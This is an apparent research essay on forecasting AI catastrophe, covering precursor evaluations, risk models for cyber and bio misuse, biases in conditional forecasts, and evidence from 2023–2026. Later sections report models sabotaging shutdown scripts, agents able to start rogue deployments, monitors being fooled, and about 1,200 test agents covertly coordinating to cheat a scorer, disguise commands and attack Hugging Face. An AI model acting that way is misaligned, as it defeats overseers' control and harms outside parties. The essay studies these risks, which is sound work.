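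In *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), the same two researchers list what must be true for this to work. Models must need the precursor to develop the dangerous ability. The tests must measure the precursor properly, and evaluators must draw it out fully. The gap between the two abilities must be longer than the time between tests, and evaluators must track everything that makes new models better, including data, algorithms and computing power. They argue that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, least of all the one about the size of the gap.

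Their other 2024 paper describes two ways a warning can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be so short that both appear between one test and the next, or a single improvement may produce both at once. For example, a new method for long-term planning might make a model better both at renting one server and at running hundreds.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested precursors directly, though only in tiny language models. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting points and tracked when each acquired induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and predict that it will continue the same way. The precursor was an internal component that looks back at the previous word or symbol. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a correlation of 0.977. It appeared about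 975 training steps before the ability, or roughly 15% of the training needed to reach it. A rule based on the models' overall prediction error predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps before the ability appeared.

Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to 20 new models in two unfamiliar setups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. The precursor also appeared before the ability in all three families of publicly released models that Howe examined. These results are good evidence against the strongest form of Barnett and Thiergart's doubts, since they show that at least one precursor gives reliable warning.

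But Howe also produced both of the errors that should worry evaluators. In one experiment, the training data rewarded models for looking back at the previous symbol even if they never learned induction. Howe prevented ten of these models from learning it, but the precursor still appeared in all ten, so every warning was a false alarm. The false alarms all disappeared when a warning also required an early sign of the ability in the model's behavior. Someone who knew only that the precursor usually comes before the ability could easily have believed all ten warnings.

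The length of the warning changed too. Halving either of two ordinary training settings made the gap between the precursor and the ability about 2.3 times as long. But the precursor's relative timing stayed nearly constant over 80 training runs, at about 84% of the way to the ability. This is a problem for a fixed-length buffer, since a gap measured on one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

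The warning would also be short, because if frontier models followed the same proportion, the dangerous ability would appear after about 19% more training than the precursor needed. Evaluators who tested each time training doubled would catch the precursor before the dangerous ability about a quarter of the time. But there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, since induction depends on a mechanism that researchers understand, and nobody has identified such a mechanism for replication. Howe limits the claims to known abilities with known precursors in small models.

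Testing for a precursor adds a third link to the chain between a test result and catastrophe, which weakens the evidence again. Suppose models show the precursor in 90% of the futures where they have the dangerous ability by the deadline and in 50% of those where they don't. Even if evaluators test for the precursor as accurately as in the first example, a positive result raises a 5% forecast of catastrophe only to 5.7%, while a negative one lowers it to 4.1%. The negative result is now slightly more informative than the positive one, but only because the forecaster assumes that models rarely acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, an assumption Barnett and Thiergart dispute.

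### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Some researchers break the link between an AI's abilities and harm into steps and ask experts about each one, instead of guessing one number for the whole link. The research group SaferAI has done the most detailed work of this kind, on cyberattacks.

Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), looked at a single step, in which a criminal group creates malware that works against a large company. The starting estimate was a 25% chance of success without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was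 the hardest task its AI could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all five.

The wide range for the best models came mostly from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For the second-hardest task, one group settled on 55–60% and the other on 33%. The first group thought that an AI that could solve such hard problems would make up for criminals' lack of skill. The second thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems at once. More puzzle scores could not have settled this, because both groups were looking at the same scores. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements mean anything, rather than from having too few of them.

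*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to whole attacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario by specifying the attacker, the target and the method.
2. Break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
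4. Choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that is relevant to each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks, with a range for each answer.
6. Draw values at random from those ranges many thousands of times and combine them, to get a distribution of yearly damage.

The researchers multiply the number of attackers by the attempts, the chances of success at each stage and the damage, so small changes compound. If AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts, the overall chance of success and the damage by 50% each, expected damage would be about five times as high.

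SaferAI and other organizations applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine human experts worked through one kind, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and language models playing five different cybersecurity experts made estimates for all nine kinds. The estimated damage was higher with the AI systems available in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the lower estimates partly to simulated experts who thought that current AI would hinder the attackers, and partly to those experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most damaging possibilities from the average.

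The human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the damage from ransomware could differ by more than a factor of ten. In almost every scenario, the range of possible damage also widened as the assumed AI got better, so the estimates are least certain for the systems that matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The method is more useful for showing experts where they disagree. People can also check the estimates against actual damage, and would have to revise them if they implied a tenfold increase and damage did not rise.

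*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how a hypothetical test result would change the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In the hypothetical, a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges find that it could also help with planning an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15–13%) if nobody took extra precautions. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1% before and 0.6% after.

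Comparing Righetti's sevenfold increase in risk with the ratios in the replication example makes it look like stronger evidence than it is, because it compares a world with the ability to a world without it, and a forecaster today has to allow for both. Someone who already thinks it's 50% likely that AI will reach that level should put the yearly risk at 0.575%, and a positive trial would raise it to 1.0%, which is less than double. In the replication example, catastrophe is also much more likely with the ability than without it (3.3 times), but learning for certain that models have it less than doubles the forecast.

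Past events give these estimates only limited support. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets its warning levels for chemical, biological and radiological weapons from a database of plots. Of the 387 chemical plots in the database, 214 led to the use of a chemical agent and only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. None of the 89 biological plots caused that many, and the framework uses the four that caused at least 10 to set an upper limit of 4%.

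According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons is how to turn demonstrated abilities into risk estimates, and it's unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk. The risk of losing control of AI is even harder to estimate. SaferAI expects its method to extend to this risk but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, where past incidents provide a starting point. There is no record of AI systems permanently escaping human control, so step 3 has no incidents to count. The method also tends to underestimate rare, extreme losses, which are the losses that matter in a forecast of catastrophe.

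### Why three tests are worth less than three times one

Evaluators rarely rely on a single test, and several negative results look much more convincing than one. If three tests of the same model were independent, and each missed the ability 20% of the time and gave a false alarm 10% of the time, three negatives would cut the chance that the model has the ability from 31.5% to 0.5%.

The three tests are not independent, because the same problem can spoil all of them. If evaluators don't know how to get a model to perform at its best, they will probably underestimate its ability to hack, earn money and copy itself. Suppose that half of the 20% miss rate comes from a shared problem that makes all three tests miss the ability together, and that the remaining misses are independent. Three negatives then leave a 6% chance that models have the ability, 12 times as high as in the first calculation.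 Most of the reduction came from the first test, which had already lowered the chance to 9%.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem for risk models. Their estimates assume that test scores are accurate. Including the possibility that evaluators had failed to draw out an AI model's abilities would raise the risk estimates in every scenario at once, and they think the probability of that failure would matter more than any other number in the risk model. The detection model by Bova and colleagues has a similar gap, since it treats new tests at a given danger level as independent of the existing ones. Real evaluators who added more tests of the same type would gain less than it predicts.

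Positive results can share a weakness too. If a model solves 30 hacking puzzles instead of a few, there is much better evidence that it can solve hacking puzzles, but an expert who thinks puzzles are too tidy to resemble real attacks will be no more worried. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods with independent weaknesses, and say that building more puzzles of the same kind won't help. A replication by a second team, using its own tools on a realistic network, would add more than the first team repeating its test with new tasks. Even then, agreement between the teams would mostly settle whether models have the ability. In the original example, being certain of that could raise a 5% forecast of catastrophe to at most 9.5%.

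## How stated conditional forecasts go wrong

The 2023 forecasts imply likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 2.5, but these ratios are only as reliable as the participants' answers. Each participant had to imagine a report that might be seven years away and state what they would then believe about the year 2100. People may be bad at this, or may have interpreted the question differently. Participants in the study forecast the replication question twice, which allows a first check on their answers.

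### Ten minutes or an hour

Participants first spent about ten minutes on the replication question, as one of 33 quick forecasts. Later they spent about an hour on a very slightly reworded version. They also gave quick and slow forecasts for the pair of worsening AI-caused disasters that was a red flag for the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians:

| | Replication, 10 minutes | Replication, 1 hour | Disasters, 10 minutes | Disasters, 1 hour |
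|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned: chance of a yes | 40% | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| Concerned: catastrophe forecast after a yes | 20% | 25% | 37% | 17% |
| Skeptical: chance of a yes | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Skeptical: catastrophe forecast after a yes | 0.25% | 1% | 0.32% | 1.3% |

The disasters question is more worrying. In the quick version, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was higher after a yes (37%) than after a no (23%). In the slow version, it was lower after a yes (17%) than after a no (23%). The researchers had tightened the wording between versions, which may explain part of the reversal, but a forecast that changes direction when the question is reworded is a poor guide to what the forecaster would believe after the event.

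The replication answers look steadier for the concerned group, whose median information value rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0032. The skeptics' median rose from 0.0000000055 to 0.00000076, about 140 times as high. Their median forecast after a yes also quadrupled, from 0.25% to 1%, but a typical skeptic did not necessarily become four times as worried. In the slow version, the median skeptic's forecast still moved only from 0.1% to 0.25%. The medians may also have come from different people. All 22 participants answered the slow version, but across the whole study they gave 647 of a possible 814 sets of forecasts.

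Nobody knows which estimate is more accurate. In an hour, forecasters can think of more ways a report could come about, but they can also talk themselves into a wrong answer. If the skeptics' figure can change 140-fold between two sittings, its exact size deserves very little weight.

### Coherent numbers can still be wrong

The researchers also checked each set of three forecasts for coherence. If someone's answers made a yes followed by catastrophe more likely than catastrophe overall, the researchers asked for a revision, and they dropped six sets that stayed incoherent. They dropped another seven that implied catastrophe was either impossible or certain after a no. The rules of probability allow such answers, but they were almost certainly mistakes. In all, the researchers dropped 13 of the 647 sets, or 2%.

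This shows that the participants understood the task, but it is very weak evidence that their forecasts were good, because the check is easy to pass. Someone who picked all three probabilities at random between 0% and 100% would pass half the time. A forecaster who puts catastrophe at 25% and a yes at 25% could give any forecast after a yes, from 0% to just under 100%, and still pass. For most of the concerned group, then, the check hardly restricted the forecast after a yes, which is the number that matters most.

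A coherence check also can't detect when a forecaster just repeats their original forecast as the conditional one. Like Eve's answer about cyberattacks, such a forecast is coherent but has an information value of zero. The median information value was zero in both groups for six questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

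A zero may mean that the forecaster thought the event was irrelevant, found the change too small to write down, judged that good and bad news cancelled out, or ran out of time after ten minutes. Rounding alone can affect the rankings. For example, a concerned forecaster at 25% who sees a 25% chance of a yes might really move to 27% on a yes but write 25% again. The true information value would be about 0.00015, which is tiny but would still exceed the concerned group's median for 12 of the study's 37 questions.

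A question can have a median value of zero because of its wording, even when forecasters think its topic is important. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their final goals. Yet a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this had a median value of zero in both groups. Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley, another concerned participant, said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". The replication question, which covers much of the same topic, was one of the strongest in the study.

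### What "if this happens" covers

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", and acknowledge that forecasters could read this in two ways. On the causal reading, forecasters say how much the event itself would raise or lower the risk, with everything else held fixed. On the evidential reading, they also account for everything they would learn about the world from the event happening.

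The two readings can give opposite answers. Rosenberg and colleagues mention AI regulation, which might reduce the risk but might also pass only because AI had become frightening. Suppose that in 1,000 possible futures, AI looks alarming in 200 and not in the other 800. Governments are much more likely to adopt strict rules in the alarming futures, and the rules halve the risk wherever they are adopted:

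| | With strict rules | Without strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming futures | 30 catastrophes in 150 (20%) | 20 catastrophes in 50 (40%) |
| Other futures | 2 catastrophes in 100 (2%) | 28 catastrophes in 700 (4%) |
| All futures | 32 catastrophes in 250 (12.8%) | 48 catastrophes in 750 (6.4%) |

Someone who learns that the rules have passed should give a forecast twice as high as someone who learns that they haven't, even though the rules cut the risk in half. Imposing the rules in every future would lower the risk to 5.6%, from 11.2% if they were imposed in none.

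Information value has to be calculated from the evidential reading, because Bayes's rule and the averaging rule are about what people learn. If a forecaster with these beliefs gives the causal answer of 5.6% instead of the evidential answer of 12.8%, the researchers' formula combines it with today's forecast of 8% and gives a forecast of 8.8% after a no, when the correct figure is 6.4%. The answers would still pass the coherence check, even though they imply that news of the rules would lower this person's forecast when it should raise it.

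Based on the participants' explanations, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of them took the evidential reading. Xander, for example, said that a year of 15% economic growth would *lower* the forecast of catastrophe to about 25%, since humanity would have had to survive a year with extremely capable AI. Xander was plainly treating growth as evidence of survival rather than as a cause of it. But a few participants may have given causal answers, and in groups of 11, a few answers can easily move the median.

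Even people who read a question the same way may have different events in mind. Skeptics may picture a milder event than worried people do when they imagine a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues credit this point to Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study before its release. The participants' comments on the replication question fit it well. James described a "Yes, but only barely", while Gus had in mind a "strong capability resolution". Wesley said the forecast "varies massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown.

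Forecasts conditional on a positive report could make people seem to disagree about evidence when they don't. Suppose two skeptics put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and both would raise it to 0.12% if a model barely passed the test and to 2% if it escaped unprompted. If one expects 95% of positive reports to be of the mild kind, their forecast conditional on a positive report is 0.21%. If the other expects an even split, theirs is 1.06%. The second stated shift is more than eight times the first, but both skeptics would react identically to any actual report.

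More detailed questions would help, though probably not with everyone. A moderator suggested a more alarming version to Blake, in which an AI told to do something harmless, such as book a table for dinner, tries to copy itself widely, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Blake called this "somewhat useful", but already accepted that some such risk was plausible and thought a limited incident might reduce the danger by alerting people to it. Definitive proof that this behavior had caused real physical harm would move Blake's forecast only "marginally".

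### How people react to weak and strong evidence

A forecaster who understands the question and has a specific report in mind must still judge how far the report should move their forecast, and experiments suggest that people make predictable errors in such judgments. The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler tested this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. In one deck, a certain share of the cards were diamonds and the rest spades, and in the other the shares were reversed. Participants saw one card and gave the probability that each deck had been picked.

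If 70% of the cards in one deck are diamonds, drawing a diamond makes that deck 70% likely. The economists varied this share from barely above 50%, where a card is almost uninformative, to about 95%. When the correct answer was below 60%, people changed their estimates too much, treating the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. When it was above about 67%, people changed their estimates too little. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

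The results fit a simple curve. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people behave on average as if it were

$$\hat{S} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

Applying the curve to someone who starts with a 5% forecast of catastrophe gives a rough prediction:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct new forecast | Predicted new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 5.5% | 5.8% |
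| 1.68 | 1.71 | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 34.5% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 51.3% | 28.6% |

People make almost no error at a ratio of 1.68, the one worked out earlier for a fairly good replication test. They would shift their forecasts about 60% too far in response to a much weaker result, such as a slightly better score on a loosely related benchmark. They would react far too little to strong evidence, such as the discovery of a model running secretly on rented servers, if that is ten times as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't. So the experiment doesn't support a general rule that forecasters' stated shifts are too small. Whether to adjust them up or down depends on how strong the evidence is, which is what people disagree about.

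Two other parts of the experiment more closely resemble awaiting a test result. In one, participants could buy up to three cards before seeing them. Most bought at least one card when the cards were too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few when the cards were strong. In the other, the card was equally likely to be nearly worthless or quite strong, and participants didn't know which. They gave 61–62% when the correct answer was about 66%. A report from evaluators is also evidence of uncertain strength, so this result is a reason to expect some underreaction to it.

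The card task differs greatly from forecasting catastrophe. Participants knew the exact share of diamonds, started from even odds and had little money at stake. A forecaster at 0.1% has no such figures and starts from very long odds, and people often give too little weight to their starting odds. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, and errors shrank over the 12 rounds. Superforecasters might therefore do better than the average participant, but they can't practise predicting catastrophe over repeated rounds.

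Evidence from markets helps with the worry about stakes. There, nobody knows the true strength of each piece of news, so the economists adapted a test that Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published in 2021. It uses the equality mentioned earlier between a coherent person's expected movement (the sum of squared changes in the forecast) and the expected fall in their uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a forecaster at 25% has a 40% chance of seeing news that justifies 40% and a 60% chance of seeing news that justifies 15%:

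- If they react correctly, the expected movement is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015. Their uncertainty falls from 0.1875 to an average of 0.1725, which is also 0.015.
- If they overreact and go to 50% or 10%, the expected movement is 0.0385, but their uncertainty falls by only 0.0335 on average. The extra 0.005 is the sign of overreaction.

This test is useful for catastrophe forecasts because no one has to wait until 2100 to apply it. It needs many forecasts, because movement and the fall in uncertainty should be equal only on average. One concerned participant in the 2023 study went from 60% to 30% in eight weeks, a movement of 0.09 while uncertainty fell by 0.03. That might be overreaction, or the news might have been surprisingly good. The test also can't catch a forecaster who never updates, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are then both zero.

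Using over 5 million bets on sports and over 4 million daily prices of stock-index options, the economists found that prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. In the options market, the switch came about two weeks before the options expired. The 2025 version of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* adds a more naturalistic experiment, with similar results. Almost all news relevant to a forecast about 2100 arrives when the outcome is far off, so the market results suggest that forecasters overreact to everyday AI news. But a few months is a long time in those markets, while catastrophe forecasts run for decades with no market price to correct them.

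Other experiments make the prediction even less certain. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden fact and overreacted when revising forecasts of an outcome. If that carries over, someone reading a replication report might update too little on whether models have the ability and too much on the chance of catastrophe. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which limited attention leads people to overreact in complex situations. AI risk is very complex, so overreaction is again the likelier error, although a lab task with a few possible states is only weak evidence about how people forecast AI risk.

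### An audience that changed its mind

People's forecasts of AI catastrophe can also move without any new test result. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event, which had a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

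Respondents chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median exaggerates the change, because most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

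How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The expert row depends on two people who lowered their answers, so it shows little except that experts didn't become more worried. The general pattern is clearer, and it fits the 2023 study, where people barely changed their answers after spending weeks on the arguments.

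Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, comparing the hypothesis that people tended to move upward with the hypothesis that upward and downward moves were equally likely. The ratio doesn't measure how strongly the talk supported the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Participants also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that people really changed their beliefs, but it isn't evidence that the new beliefs were more accurate. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and there was no comparison group. The audience's median estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

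An hour of discussion raised the newcomers' forecasts by 12 points, more than the 7.6 points Yael expected from an official finding that AI could replicate and evade shutdown. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but how people hear about a finding, and who explains it to them, could clearly move their forecasts as much as the finding itself. A conditional forecast written alone in 2023 doesn't account for these influences. That may be appropriate if the forecaster wants to record what the evidence justifies, but it makes the forecast a poor prediction of what the public will believe. Kestin and Soares didn't ask people beforehand how much they expected their forecasts to change, which would have been easy and very useful.

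### Whether AI forecasters do better

An AI forecaster can answer thousands of conditional questions and readily revise its answers. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that several companies already sell conditional forecasts. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what a conditional was. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute expects to have a better measure within a few months.

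Conditional forecasts are hard to score, whether they come from humans or AIs. People can grade a forecast of the chance of catastrophe if a question resolves yes only when it does resolve yes, and then only once they know whether the catastrophe happened. If each condition has a 1% chance of coming true, as the median skeptic believed of the replication question, 100 questions will yield about one forecast that can be scored. The practical solution is to ask many short-range questions with likelier conditions and check whether the conditional forecasts score better than the unconditional ones.

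That still wouldn't test causal forecasts. In Alexander's example, if voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, a Democratic victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. An AI could try to separate correlation from causation by forecasting every combination of the relevant background facts, such as whether the economy was already weak. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. This works only if the list includes the facts that matter, and Alexander knows of no study of how well it does.

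Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, to get correct answers they can check forecasts against. They can replay a saved game many times and count the outcomes, or change one thing and measure the effect. Suppose that in 1,000 replays, the player later loses the capital in 45% of the games in which they go to war, partly because players tend to start wars when they are already in trouble. If the researchers start the war in every replay, the player loses the capital only 30% of the time. The correct conditional forecast is 45% and the correct causal forecast is 30%, so an AI that answers 30% to both questions has made the same mistake that could have affected the 2023 answers.

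Alexander sees no obvious reason why the *gap* between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting should differ between the game and the world. It might differ because a game has fixed rules, unlike a catastrophe forecast. Forecasters who do well on other subjects have also done badly on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months.

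Researchers could check stated conditional forecasts more directly, without waiting for a catastrophe or relying on a game. They could ask AI forecasters and people what they would believe after each of many specific test reports due in the next few months, then ask again when the reports appear. Single cases would prove little, because the later forecasts will also reflect other news. But over hundreds of reports, the forecasts made after positive results should on average match what the forecasters said they would believe. If the forecasts consistently move twice as far as the forecasters said they would, either the stated shifts are too small or the later reactions are too large. Comparing how much the forecasts move with how much their uncertainty falls would help to tell which.

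## Test results since 2023 and how forecasts responded

Some of these checks are already possible. Evaluators have tested models for parts of the replication question since 2023, and several groups of forecasters have revisited questions they had answered before. So far, the test results have changed much more than the forecasts.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 for the abilities in the replication question. In March 2023, weeks before the adversarial collaboration began, OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at replicating on its own, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild". In effect, the 22 forecasters were estimating the chance that evaluators would report by 2030 that a model was effective at these tasks.

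In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University claimed an early success in getting AI models to copy themselves. They told two openly available models to do so, and one got a separate copy running in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The weights were already on the machine, so the models didn't have to steal, pay for or hide anything.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which splits replication into 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights from poorly protected servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute later reported that the best success rates on its replication tests rose from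 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Shutdown tests have mostly measured what models do when shutdown interferes with a task. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models simple math problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that this behavior disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. Editing one script is also far easier than staying online while a company tries to find and shut down every copy.

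METR's own judgments have become more worrying. In November 2025, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, whose near successors it had already thought unlikely to pose a risk of "rogue replication". By spring 2026 METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusions:

- The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.
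- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

Stealth was one of the agents' clear weaknesses. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Models at that time had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought the monitors would be very hard for them to beat.

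That protection may be weakening. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models work without writing out their reasoning, had predicted that they could do tasks that take people 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. The security firm Irregular found less change in stealth itself. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for the older model.

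Evaluators are also losing the ability to measure the best models reliably. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts. It considered none of the three a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that models become harder to measure as they improve.

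Companies' reports are more alarming about other abilities than about replication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as "High" in AI self-improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the replication question doesn't cover.

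### The attack on Hugging Face

The most striking evidence came from an OpenAI evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on the impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other in the system they used to install software.

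METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flags", the data they had to submit as proof of success. They didn't submit them because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built such a check.

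Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, and one coordinated much of the effort. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also learned to disguise the commands they ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such disguises, though all were on a small scale.

Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, and many recognized that doing so was beyond their task. This partly answers Blake's objection that evaluators might pressure a model into behavior they could call a warning sign. The incident also shows that testing a single agent can underestimate what a group can do. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

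The attack still doesn't show that AI agents can replicate on their own. METR's main findings don't include any attempt by the agents to copy their weights, earn money or resist shutdown. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 for reasons METR doesn't know, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day.

METR's investigation had limits. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, had to use unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and did not investigate a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which agents escaped test environments to cheat, and that METR had already documented dozens more across the major companies.

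### Where the three parts stand

| Part of the question | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Devise effective strategies for replication | Models have copied themselves under easy conditions and can do most of the component tasks | Probably met, since the rules ask only for a workable plan |
| Acquire resources effectively | Models can rent computers in tests, but they struggled with identity checks in 2025 | Partly met |
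| Evade deactivation in the wild | Models have sabotaged shutdown scripts, but in early 2026 they could not have survived a determined shutdown effort | Not met |

No evaluator appears to have concluded that any model has all three abilities. METR's spring finding is the closest to a direct answer on the third, and it is negative. But METR expected that answer to become less secure within months, and the deadline is still four years away. The skeptics' median of 1% for a yes now looks much too low, and even the concerned group's 25% may be too low.

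The question could also resolve no even if something equally serious happens. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) lists the eight routes to catastrophe that the company considers, including "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment". In the latter, the model stays on its developer's computers, so it doesn't have to steal its weights or pay for hardware.

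### Forecasts of AI progress were too low

Forecasters mostly didn't see these abilities coming so soon. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked four questions about AI progress from its 2022 tournament, three on standard benchmark scores and one on a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the AI experts 24.6%.

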